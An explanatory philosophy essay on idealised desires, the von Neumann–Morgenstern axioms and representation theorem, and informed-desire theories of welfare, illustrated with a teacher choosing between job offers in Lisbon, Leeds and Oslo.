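# Idealised desires, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and when a change of preferences is an improvement

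## What are idealised desires, and what do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require?

An idealised desire is a desire that a person would have under better conditions than her actual ones, for example with more information or in a calmer mood. Philosophers appeal to such desires because people often want things that do them no good, so a theory of welfare that counts every actual desire seems to count too many. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, offers a further standard for correcting preferences, a short list of conditions usually stated as four axioms. The axioms go back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks risky options by a kind of average. Philosophers disagree about whether an idealised person's preferences would have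 to satisfy the axioms, and about how to tell a change that improves someone's preferences from one that makes them worse.

### Three ways to correct a want

Suppose a schoolteacher, Nadia, has been offered posts abroad in Lisbon, Leeds and Oslo. She wants the Lisbon post largely because she believes the contract is permanent, but it runs for only a year. When she compares the posts in pairs, she prefers Lisbon to Leeds for the weather, Leeds to Oslo because her sister lives in Leeds, and Oslo to Lisbon for the pay. For the past week she has also slept three hours a night, felt wonderful, and wanted to turn down all three posts and put her savings into a restaurant, an idea that never attracted her before.

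Someone could start correcting Nadia's preferences in three ways. Idealising by information means asking what she would want if she knew the terms of the contract and everything else relevant to the choice. Idealising by coherence means asking what she would want if her preferences at this moment satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms, which they violate because her preferences among the three cities form a circle. Idealising by state of mind means asking what she would want if she were rested and in her usual mood.

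Making one of these corrections does not guarantee the others. Nadia could learn everything about the contract and still have the same circular preferences, based on weather, her sister and pay. During her elated week, she could rank every option consistently, with the restaurant first, and know exactly how many restaurants fail. Coherence alone also doesn't determine what she should want, because reversing any one of her three preferences would break the circle, and each reversal would put a different city first.

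State of mind is the hardest of these to specify, because someone has to say which state has authority. An exercise in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a person who must order tonight's drinks in advance. Sober, she prefers one drink to none or two. After one drink she often prefers another. She need not lack any fact at either time, and more information would not tell her which of the two preferences to obey. (Mania, which goes far beyond a good week and little sleep, raises the same problem in a much more serious form.)

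### Preferences, desires and lotteries

The axioms apply to preferences, while talk of idealisation is mostly about desires. A preference is a comparative attitude, in which a person favours one option over another or is indifferent between them. A desire concerns one thing at a time, as when Nadia wants sunshine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* uses this contrast to separate preference from notions such as being desired or being good. One simple way to connect preferences and desires is to say that a person desires something when she prefers its being so to its not being so. Conditions on preferences are then also conditions on desires.

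Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains choices. The difference matters when a person is mistaken about her options. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone takes the apple because she thinks the banana is made of wax. Her choice does not show that she prefers apples to real bananas.

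A wrong belief of that sort affects only what philosophers call derived preferences. Nadia's preference for Lisbon derives in part from her preference for secure work and her belief about the contract. A preference is fundamental when a person does not hold it merely because of beliefs about what the option will lead to. The same lecture notes contrast wanting a hammer, which depends on wanting to hang a picture, with wanting a headache to stop, which most people want for no further reason. They also describe someone who wants a party invitation, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. This person's attitude to the party changes twice, but their fundamental preferences need not have changed.

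The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that evidence and argument cannot correct fundamental desires. If he was right, information corrects only derived preferences, but it can still cause fundamental ones to change without supplying a reason. For example, reading about slaughterhouses may put someone off the taste of meat, although she has learned nothing about how meat tastes. So "what she would want if informed" can cover two quite different processes.

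The last notion the axioms need is that of a lottery, an option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities. A job application with a 30 per cent chance of success is a lottery in this sense. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the probabilities as objective chances, not as degrees of belief. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, adds the assumptions that the person knows the probabilities and does not care what device produces them.

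### The four axioms

A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that she either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. A, B and C may be plain outcomes or lotteries.

Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them (A ≿ B or B ≿ A). For example, a traveller choosing between an eight o'clock train and a nine o'clock bus must prefer one or be indifferent. The axiom excludes preference gaps, which are pairs of options between which a person has neither a preference nor indifference. Gaps are easy to imagine when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

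Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, must like tea at least as much as milk. Nadia's preferences among the three cities violate transitivity.

Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, written B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C. Some authors, including the researcher Abram Demski, state the axiom in this form. Others require only that one gamble on A and C be better than B and another be worse, and given the remaining axioms the two versions are equivalent. For example, let A be dinner at a good restaurant across town, B dinner at home, and C death in a crash on the way. Most people will drive to the restaurant when the risk of a crash is tiny and would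 stay at home if it were large. Continuity implies that at some risk in between, they would be indifferent.

Not everyone agrees with continuity that a reasonable person must have such a point for every triple. *VNM expected utility theory* observes that, on the strictest reading, someone who prefers green socks to red ones must accept some reduction in her chance of immortality to get the green ones. She could instead let sock colour decide only between options that are equal on everything more important. In 1952 Melvin Hausner developed a theory of such preferences, which drops continuity and ranks options by a list of utilities in order of priority. This changes little in practice, because exact ties on the more important matters are rare and the first utility on the list behaves almost exactly like a VNM utility. Dropping any of the other three axioms would probably change more.

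Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. For any C and any p above 0, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, but the kitchen may be closed, in which case she gets a sandwich whatever she orders. She should still prefer to order soup, because the possible sandwich is the same either way. Independence has attracted more attempts at revision than any other axiom. Some defences of it, like some defences of transitivity, rely on money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off by her own preferences.

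*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, reduction, which requires a person to be indifferent between lotteries that give the same final outcomes with the same overall probabilities. For example, a prize that depends on two fair coins both landing heads must be as good as a one-in-four chance of the same prize. Reduction follows automatically if a lottery is defined as an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* defines lotteries this way, so it needs only four axioms.

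### The theorem, and how it measures utility

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If she chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Such numbers are useless for judging risks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

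Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that preferences between gambles contain the missing information, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later found a simpler route to it. Their representation theorem runs as follows. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each weighted by its probability:

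EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with b the best and w the worst. By continuity, every outcome x in between is as good as some lottery between b and w. Let u(x) be the chance of b in that lottery. Now take any lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. By independence, we can replace each outcome with its matching lottery without making the whole better or worse. The result is a two-stage lottery whose only final prizes are b and w. Its overall chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Independence also implies that a greater chance of b is better than a smaller one. By completeness and transitivity, the original lotteries therefore rank in order of expected utility.

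The proof doubles as a method of measurement. Suppose that Nadia, having thought again about the pay, now ranks Lisbon (A) above Leeds (B) and Leeds above Oslo (C). Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Offer her Leeds for certain against a gamble between Lisbon and Oslo, and vary the odds. At an even chance she takes Leeds, at nine in ten she takes the gamble, and at a 0.7 chance of Lisbon and a 0.3 chance of Oslo she does not mind. So

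u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Options outside the range work in a similar way. Suppose she prefers a post in Rome to one in Lisbon, and is indifferent between Lisbon for certain and an even chance of Rome or Oslo. Then half of u(Rome) must equal 1, so Rome has utility 2.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. If she had set Oslo at 1 and Lisbon at 5, Leeds would have been at 3.8, since each new number is four times the old one plus one. Any two utility functions u and u′ that represent the same preferences are related by u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero. On every such scale, Leeds lies seven tenths of the way from Oslo to Lisbon, but "twice as good as Oslo" has no meaning.

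### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms do not restrict what a person may want. Hume said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, and someone with that preference can satisfy all four axioms. So can a person who is indifferent between all outcomes, since a function that gives every outcome the same number represents her preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a woman whose abusive partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him. Her utility function represents that desire at full strength, but this does not imply approval of it, and one may still say that she ought to have other desires.

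The axioms also don't specify how finely to describe an outcome. In the same lecture notes, Emily picks a red mug over a blue one more or less at random, and later turns down a pound to swap it for the blue one. Her preferences look inconsistent if the outcomes are just mugs and money, but not if giving up something she already owns is part of the outcome. A description should include everything the person cares about, but if theorists can add details without limit, they can make almost any behaviour fit the axioms, and satisfying the axioms is then no achievement. Anyone who proposes to correct Nadia's preferences until they are coherent therefore needs some independent view of which differences between outcomes matter to her.

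Utility in this sense measures neither pleasure nor welfare. Economists before the twentieth century often used the word for a quantity of pleasure, and the older meaning still causes confusion. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against mistaking the VNM function for "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". A mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children gives that outcome a high utility, although she may be worse off for it. Utility also reflects attitudes to risk. Nadia's 0.7 may mean that she likes Leeds nearly as much as Lisbon, or that she dislikes gambling with her career, and the procedure does not separate the two. Utilities also cannot be compared between people. A colleague with exactly the same preferences, 0.7 included, might be delighted with Lisbon, while Nadia finds it only the least bad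 option. Reading u(B) as the amount of good that Leeds would do Nadia requires an assumption that the theorem does not supply.

The theorem is a mathematical result and does not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that a norm would also need the premises that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the function the theorem provides is her true utility function. The theorem only links these premises. A critic can reject the first, for example by defending preference gaps, or accept it and doubt that a number derived from gambles measures how strongly anyone wants anything. The axioms also constrain preferences only at a single time. Nadia could satisfy them all on Monday and again on Tuesday with the opposite ranking, and the theorem would apply to her on both days.

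### What an ideal is for

How much these gaps matter depends on what the ideal is for. One use is to measure welfare. Nadia's brother wants to do her a favour this week, and he may reasonably ask what she would want if she were rested and knew about the contract, without expecting her to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, though several defend views on which only refined preferences count.

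An ideal can also serve as a standard of rationality, and the axioms usually play this role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting account of rationality minimal, since it doesn't address which desires are appropriate. By this standard, Nadia's circular preferences among cities are irrational even if all three offers fall through and the preferences never make her worse off.

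The remaining use of idealised desires is as a direction in which to change oneself. This use needs more justification, because Nadia would be giving up preferences she now has. Her brother can consider what a better-informed Nadia would want and leave the real one as she is. If she tries to become that person, it matters what she would lose and whether she would be glad of the change. Coherence alone is not enough reason to change, since a drug could make her ranking perfectly coherent by leaving her caring only about the restaurant, or about nothing at all.

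The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms might therefore be a sound test of rational preference but a poor guide to what is good for Nadia or what she should try to become. Should idealised desires, which are already corrected for ignorance and distorting moods, also have to obey the axioms? And when a person's preferences change, what makes the change an improvement?

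## Why count what people would want if informed, and does informing them give one answer?

The simplest desire theory of welfare holds that a person benefits when she gets what she wants. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), illustrates the usual difficulty with a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently become severely allergic to cherries. Eating it would make him ill. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the theory can't avoid this problem by ignoring desires for mere means, as it could with Nadia's desire for a post she wrongly thinks is permanent.

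People also fail to want things that would be good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (David Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart but would be unhappy with him, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it. The most influential desire theories handle both cases by counting what the person would want if she knew what the marriage or the pineapple would be like. Philosophers call such a theory a full-information account when it assumes she knows everything relevant to her choice.

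Most defenders of informed-desire theories are subjectivists about welfare, meaning they think that a person's desires make things good for her. On a rival view, informed desires are only evidence of what benefits people, much as a doctor's opinion is evidence of a disease. Much of the dispute about idealisation depends on this difference.

### Sidgwick, Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected to Thomas Hobbes's claim that people call good whatever they desire. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. Sidgwick thought the man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they have too little influence on what he wants now. The champagne might also disappoint him. And prudent people stop longing for what they cannot get, such as fine weather or perfect health, without thinking it any less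 good. Sidgwick therefore suggested that a thing is good in proportion to how strongly a person would desire it if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it.

That definition covers a single result. For a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick had to include consequences, and he saw that it was not enough to ask whether the person would later regret his choice, because some ways of living change what people want. A man might sink into the life of "a contented pig" and die without regret, when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a person's future good as what he would now seek if he could foresee and fully imagine the consequences of every course open to him. The definition changes the man's knowledge and imagination but keeps his present tendencies to desire one thing over another, so the contentment he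 would come to feel is not enough to make that life good for him.

Sidgwick thought this account intelligible but preferred to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Even complete foresight does not supply that standard. Later desire theorists mostly kept the requirement of foresight and dropped the appeal to reason.

Richard Brandt turned the correction into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and sees which of her desires remain. Nobody tells her what is worth wanting. The rational desires are those that would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Suppose her parents punished her for playing, and as an adult she can't bear to relax. If she reminds herself often enough that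 play no longer brings punishment, the aversion may fade as other conditioned responses do. If it does, Brandt would call it irrational.

Brandt's procedure takes as given the ordinary ways in which a person learns and unlearns her responses. Any desire that survives exposure to the facts counts as rational, however strange it is. But conditioning also produced many desires that seem unobjectionable. Someone whose love of the seaside began with happy childhood holidays might lose it if she reminded herself every day that the sea was not what had made those holidays happy. It would be odd to conclude that her love of the sea was a mistake.

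The economist John Harsanyi wanted to build a measure of social welfare out of individual preferences, excluding foolish ones. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his "true" preferences. These are the preferences he would have if he knew "all the relevant factual information", always reasoned with "the greatest possible care", and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi insisted that the standard is still the person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. On his view, saying that someone wants what is bad for him can only mean that what he wants now conflicts with his preferences at some deeper level.

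The condition on state of mind allows Nadia's brother to discount her desire for the restaurant, no matter how well she knows the figures. But someone who feels better and thinks faster than ever may sincerely believe that her current state of mind is the right one.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), restated the view in terms of informed preferences, those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his easy case, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that would not help. Addiction is harder, because an addict may know exactly what the drug does to him and still have reasons on both sides. Harsanyi took the addict's informed preference to be whatever he decides after reflection, whether to quit or to carry on. If he decides to quit, and shows that he means it by seeking help, that remains his informed preference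 even on days when he gives in.

Harsanyi then added that the preferences must be genuine. He excluded the preferences that people with a mental illness or a compulsion may seem to have for compulsive behaviour, such as endless hand-washing, and those that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. This requirement excludes some of the preferences that the condition on state of mind excluded in 1982. Requiring only that people be informed would not exclude them, since a compulsive hand-washer may know that his hands are clean.

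Harsanyi's theory also combines idealised preferences with the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. In Sen and Williams's collection, he used VNM utilities to measure how much things matter to people, because he took a willingness to run large risks for something as a sign of wanting it intensely. A person who risked his life escaping from a despotic government in order to go to university evidently cared a great deal about education. But a person has such utilities only if his preferences obey the axioms, and full information does not guarantee that they will. Perfectly careful reasoning guarantees it only if violating an axiom is a mistake in reasoning, which is disputed.

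(Harsanyi also removed sadism, envy and malice from his measure of social welfare. He did so on moral grounds, and he accepted that such preferences might well be among a person's true ones.)

All of these proposals rely on what the improved person would want for herself, which may not help her as she actually is. In an example of James Griffin's that Heathwood discusses, a man who does not like caviar might want it if he fully appreciated its taste. Giving him caviar now would not benefit him, because he would first have to learn to appreciate it. Philosophers call this error the conditional fallacy, which is trying to settle what is true of a person by imagining conditions that would change the very features in question. For example, swimming lessons could help a beginner even though an omniscient person would have no use for them.

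Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by turning the improved person into an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces the passage, in which an ordinary man, A, acquires unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and so becomes A+. A+ then says "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were back in A's situation. A+ uses his own knowledge and reasoning to advise on A's existing tastes, limits and circumstances, so he can recommend a sandwich to A even if he himself loves caviar.

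Even critics of full-information accounts regard this as progress. But Heathwood points out that A+ could find A's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wish him ill. One could stipulate that A+ wants only what is good for A, but the theory would then be circular, because it would define what is good for A as whatever someone who wants what is good for A would want for him. A may also be unable to take the advice. If A+ wants A to want something, there should be some reasonable way for A to come to want it, but A+ may know things that he could never explain to A. The advice would then depend partly on how well the two can communicate, which seems to have little to do with A's welfare.

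### Does a subjectivist have any reason to idealise?

In 2005 David Enoch asked what reason a subjectivist has to correct desires. He drew a comparison with a watch, in a passage Sobel quotes at length. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check the watch's battery, because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading made it that time, whatever it showed would be correct, and a flat battery would not matter. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, so on the face of it they have no more reason to improve desires than the owner of such a watch has to change its battery.

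Enoch considered several replies. Counting informed desires does give more believable results, but he thought that many theories could be adjusted to do the same, and that a good one needs some further rationale. David Lewis had pointed out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch agreed, but thought they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He objected less to subjectivists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

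Sobel's own answer is that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, not for the option itself. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart longs for a marriage that is not available. He supports this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first. They can design the test without knowing which flavour will win, and without supposing that one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it. The facts the test must get right are facts about how each flavour tastes to her. In the same way, idealisation corrects a person's picture of her options and leaves her to judge them.

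Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give the answers he already believed would be unlikely to pick this one, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch also argued that subjectivists ought to start from actual desires, because they were drawn to subjectivism by the idea that a person's good must engage her as she really is. Sobel replies that a good can suit someone who does not yet want it. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd for a visitor to refuse to ask on the ground that the desires he formed after hearing the answer would not be his own.

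This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies much less idealisation than many theorists want. It supports giving Nadia an accurate picture of life in Lisbon and, as with the toothpaste, removing anything that would distort the picture. It gives no reason to make her preferences transitive, since they could remain circular even if she had a perfectly accurate picture of all three cities. Sobel mentions a different rationale, that a person who forms desires in light of the facts is more rational. He sets it aside because the theorists he is defending seem not to have relied on it. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. Anyone who argues that idealised desires must be coherent would probably have to rely on the rationale Sobel sets aside.

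The other way to answer Enoch is to stop idealising. Heathwood defends actual desires by distinguishing what is good in itself for a person from what is good for him overall. Eating the cherry pie is good in itself for the man who longs for it, unaware that he is allergic. It is bad for him overall, because being ill frustrates his other desires, such as not to feel sick and to go for a hike. An informed-desire theory requires that the man would stop wanting the pie if he knew about the allergy, but he might still want it, and Heathwood's answer works in either case.

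It can probably also deal with the pineapple without appealing to a hypothetical person. Heathwood discusses a view on which to find an experience pleasant is to want to be having it. If that is right, someone who tries pineapple and loves it acquires an actual desire as she eats and satisfies it at the same moment.

Not every actual desire seems to count, however. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) discusses Derek Parfit's case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and supplies you with more for life. Each morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction has made your life much better, which is hard to believe. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, and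 doing so does not seem to do him any good either. Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting something, being disposed to go after it and finding it genuinely appealing, and counts only desires of the second kind. He prefers this to idealising desires, which he rejects in every form.

Enoch would ask Heathwood for a rationale too, as he asked Donald Hubin, who counted only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood defends his distinction largely by arguing that it gives the right results in hard examples, which Enoch would not accept as enough. But Heathwood also shows that philosophers drew the distinction in other fields for other purposes. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) notes that Lin has likewise argued that an account of welfare does not need idealisation.

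Appealing to actual desires also doesn't help someone whose desires conflict. Heathwood can say that each satisfaction counts for something and add them up, and that may be enough to measure how well a life goes. But Nadia can't use the total to decide which of her circular preferences to give up.

### How much can one person know?

Vivid information sometimes changes desires in ways unrelated to the merits of the options. In Allan Gibbard's example, someone who kept vividly in mind what was happening in her companions' digestive systems might be too disgusted to want to dine with them, but we wouldn't conclude that dinner with friends does her no good. Brandt's procedure is especially open to this objection because it relies on presenting information repeatedly and vividly.

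The natural reply is to give her only the relevant information. If the purpose is an accurate forecast, as Sobel holds, information is relevant when it helps her see what the evening would be like for her. Information about stomachs fails this test because she would not see anyone's stomach that evening. Other cases are less clear. The person who goes off meat after reading about slaughterhouses has learned nothing about its taste, but she may say that where meat comes from is part of what she is choosing when she orders it. Whether she is right depends on what she cares about, which is what we were using the procedure to find out.

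A more radical objection is that no single person could have all the relevant information. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel argued along these lines in the 1980s and 1990s. Sobel's example is the first kiss. To compare the people she might have had her first kiss with, a person would have to know what each first kiss would be like. But after one, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. The same goes for whole lives. A cloistered religious life is partly a matter of not having lived any other way, so someone who has sampled a career in politics first will not find out what that life is like for a lifelong nun.

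One might have her forget each life before trying the next, but she has to recall the lives to compare them. If all the memories come back at once, she remembers a life of innocence from the point of view of someone who has had every experience. If they stay hidden, she has to rely on reports, and a report of a first kiss gives her much less than Sidgwick's emotional forecast would. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses its best rationale to the extent that it cannot provide this forecast. He still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available, though he does not claim to have answered every objection to them.

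The person at the end of the process may also have no authority over the one at the beginning. Roberto Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes Loeb's worry that a fully informed counterpart would be too different from the actual person for his motivations to matter, and Rosati's that an actual person might not recognise the counterpart's judgements as authoritative. Both worries grow as the counterpart gains more information. Nadia would probably listen to a version of herself who had spent a month in Lisbon, but she has less reason to listen to one who remembers living ten thousand lives, in most of which she never became a teacher.

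Fumagalli, writing in *Philosophy of Science*, responds by dropping the requirement of full information. He distinguishes three theories. Actual-preference theories count whatever people prefer now. Ideal-preference theories, among which he includes Harsanyi's, count what people would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed-preference theories count the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Fumagalli concedes that critics have cast doubt on the actual and ideal versions, and he calls the ideal one untenable. He defends the informed version against five objections, including that people have no coherent inner self behind their errors and that nobody could reconstruct informed preferences in practice.

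Fumagalli's version is more modest because its two conditions, information and consistency (such as transitivity), come in degrees. Informed and ideal theories both impose these conditions because neither alone ensures that people prefer what is better for them. (Some authors, including Dale Dorsey, speak of coherence instead of consistency.) Fumagalli allows that satisfying partly inconsistent and incompletely informed preferences can still make someone better off, and that how much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice. A patient deciding about surgery, for example, should know more than a customer choosing a sandwich.

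This avoids the problem of the ten thousand lives and fits how people ordinarily advise each other. It also means someone has to judge how much information and consistency a given choice requires. Critics such as Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli cites, already complained that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are "inescapably normative" ideas. A standard that varies from case to case requires more such judgements, though each may be easier to make. But a theory that tolerates some inconsistency clearly does not require an idealised person to satisfy all the VNM axioms.

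### Does reflection end in one place?

Even someone who could take in all the information would have to learn it in some order. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value, which he found attractive but had come to doubt. He argues that different routes to the same information might lead to very different values. This happens all the time in ordinary life. A man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, so he moves there, reads Seneca and makes new friends, and what he cares about changes. Had he read other books first, he might have found Seneca dull.

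Professional training does not seem to remove these effects. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were trolley cases, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. In the earlier study, it also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. In the later study, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew the dilemmas, or among those who had to pause and consider other versions of the case before answering.

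The experiments undermine the assumption that careful and knowledgeable people will naturally correct for the order in which they met the cases. But the participants made their judgements in a single sitting, so the results do not show that people who reflected for years would reach different conclusions from one another. Years of reflection might remove the differences, or might increase them if an early judgement shapes which arguments a person later finds convincing.

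It is also not always clear which changes along the way are insights. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, without containing any falsehoods or bad arguments. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If full information includes the novel, her idealised self is an egoist who thinks the altruist has missed something. To the altruist, the book looks more like brainwashing. Unlike with a question of fact, no independent truth settles which of them is right, because on this view of value her idealised attitudes are supposed to make things valuable for her.

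Much greater powers of thought only make this worse. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around among tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the attraction in terms ordinary Joe could follow, but says it is a little like happiness. Ordinary Joe is inclined to choose a world of happy puppies instead, and galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious, or his tastes may just have changed.

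The best-known attempt to put an ideal of this kind to practical use is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, giving weight to these extrapolated wishes where they converge. By including this restriction, Yudkowsky accepted that the wishes might not converge. The restriction also makes the result depend on how much people would still agree after the extrapolation, an empirical question that nobody is in a position to answer.

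Some convergence is likely. Carlsmith thinks that few of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or to maximising the amount of helium in the universe, and that someone might reasonably defer to all of them on the points where they agree. Brian Tomasik, in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), grants that there is more than one way to idealise and that different ways might give significantly different results, but he thinks it better to choose a plausible one than not to idealise at all. That is sensible advice for a brother who wants to do Nadia a favour, since most plausible procedures will agree that she should read the contract before she signs it. It helps less if someone thinks that the outcome of idealisation is what makes things good for her, because there would then be no fact about what is good for her, or several, where the procedures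 disagree.

### Choosing a procedure already takes a standard

If different procedures lead to different results, a person needs some way to choose among them. She might look for a procedure that is correct regardless of what she thinks of it. Carlsmith considers full information the best candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. But if Hume was right about fundamental desires, and partial knowledge does not resolve a conflict between two things that Nadia wants for their own sake, it is hard to see why complete knowledge would. Theorists who notice this add conditions such as empathy, vivid imagination or a cool hour for reflection, but each addition involves a value judgement. For example, Carlsmith asks why the hour should be cool rather than hot, a question that cannot be settled by logic or the facts.

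She could choose the procedure that she endorses. This is the natural choice for a subjectivist, and Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wish we were is a version of it. Yet people are often as divided about whom they wish to be as they are about everything else, and it is not obvious why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she did not want this. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Most readers will side with it, but they may do so because malice is bad, not because the wish is second-order. If Harriet felt a spontaneous kindness that she wished to be rid of because she thought it weak, the same readers would probably side with the kindness.

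Relying on endorsement also means that a person can't be wrong about procedures. She may prefer one that fixes her present beliefs early and never exposes them to the evidence. An onlooker wants to say that she wouldn't choose this procedure if she knew better. But "if she knew better" refers to a further idealisation, which someone then has to specify. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on the question using the best system.

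Requiring that people at least approve, afterwards, of the procedure that shaped their values does not help much, because almost any procedure that produces firm values can pass that test. A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will be glad of the brainwashing, because it led him to what he now regards as the point of life.

Checking each step doesn't end the regress either. Suppose a person's good is whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, where no copy may take a step of reasoning until another ten have examined it for just as long. We would naturally then ask for a hundred copies, or a million years, or someone to examine the examiners. In practice, a person would stop when more checking wasn't worth the trouble. But that reason for stopping isn't available if the outcome is what makes something good for her, because stopping elsewhere might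 have made something else good for her.

One could avoid the regress by naming a single goal for correcting preferences. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, taken to their logical conclusion, imply that happiness is what ultimately matters. That would provide a standard for judging procedures, but it would mean giving up the idea that a person's own wants have the final say.

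Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate the selves they would become and must partly create themselves, often in the present. He does not think this makes reflection useless, since people can still make mistakes about how to get what they value, and can decide how much authority to give various hypothetical selves. But on his view, no idealised self can make that decision for them.

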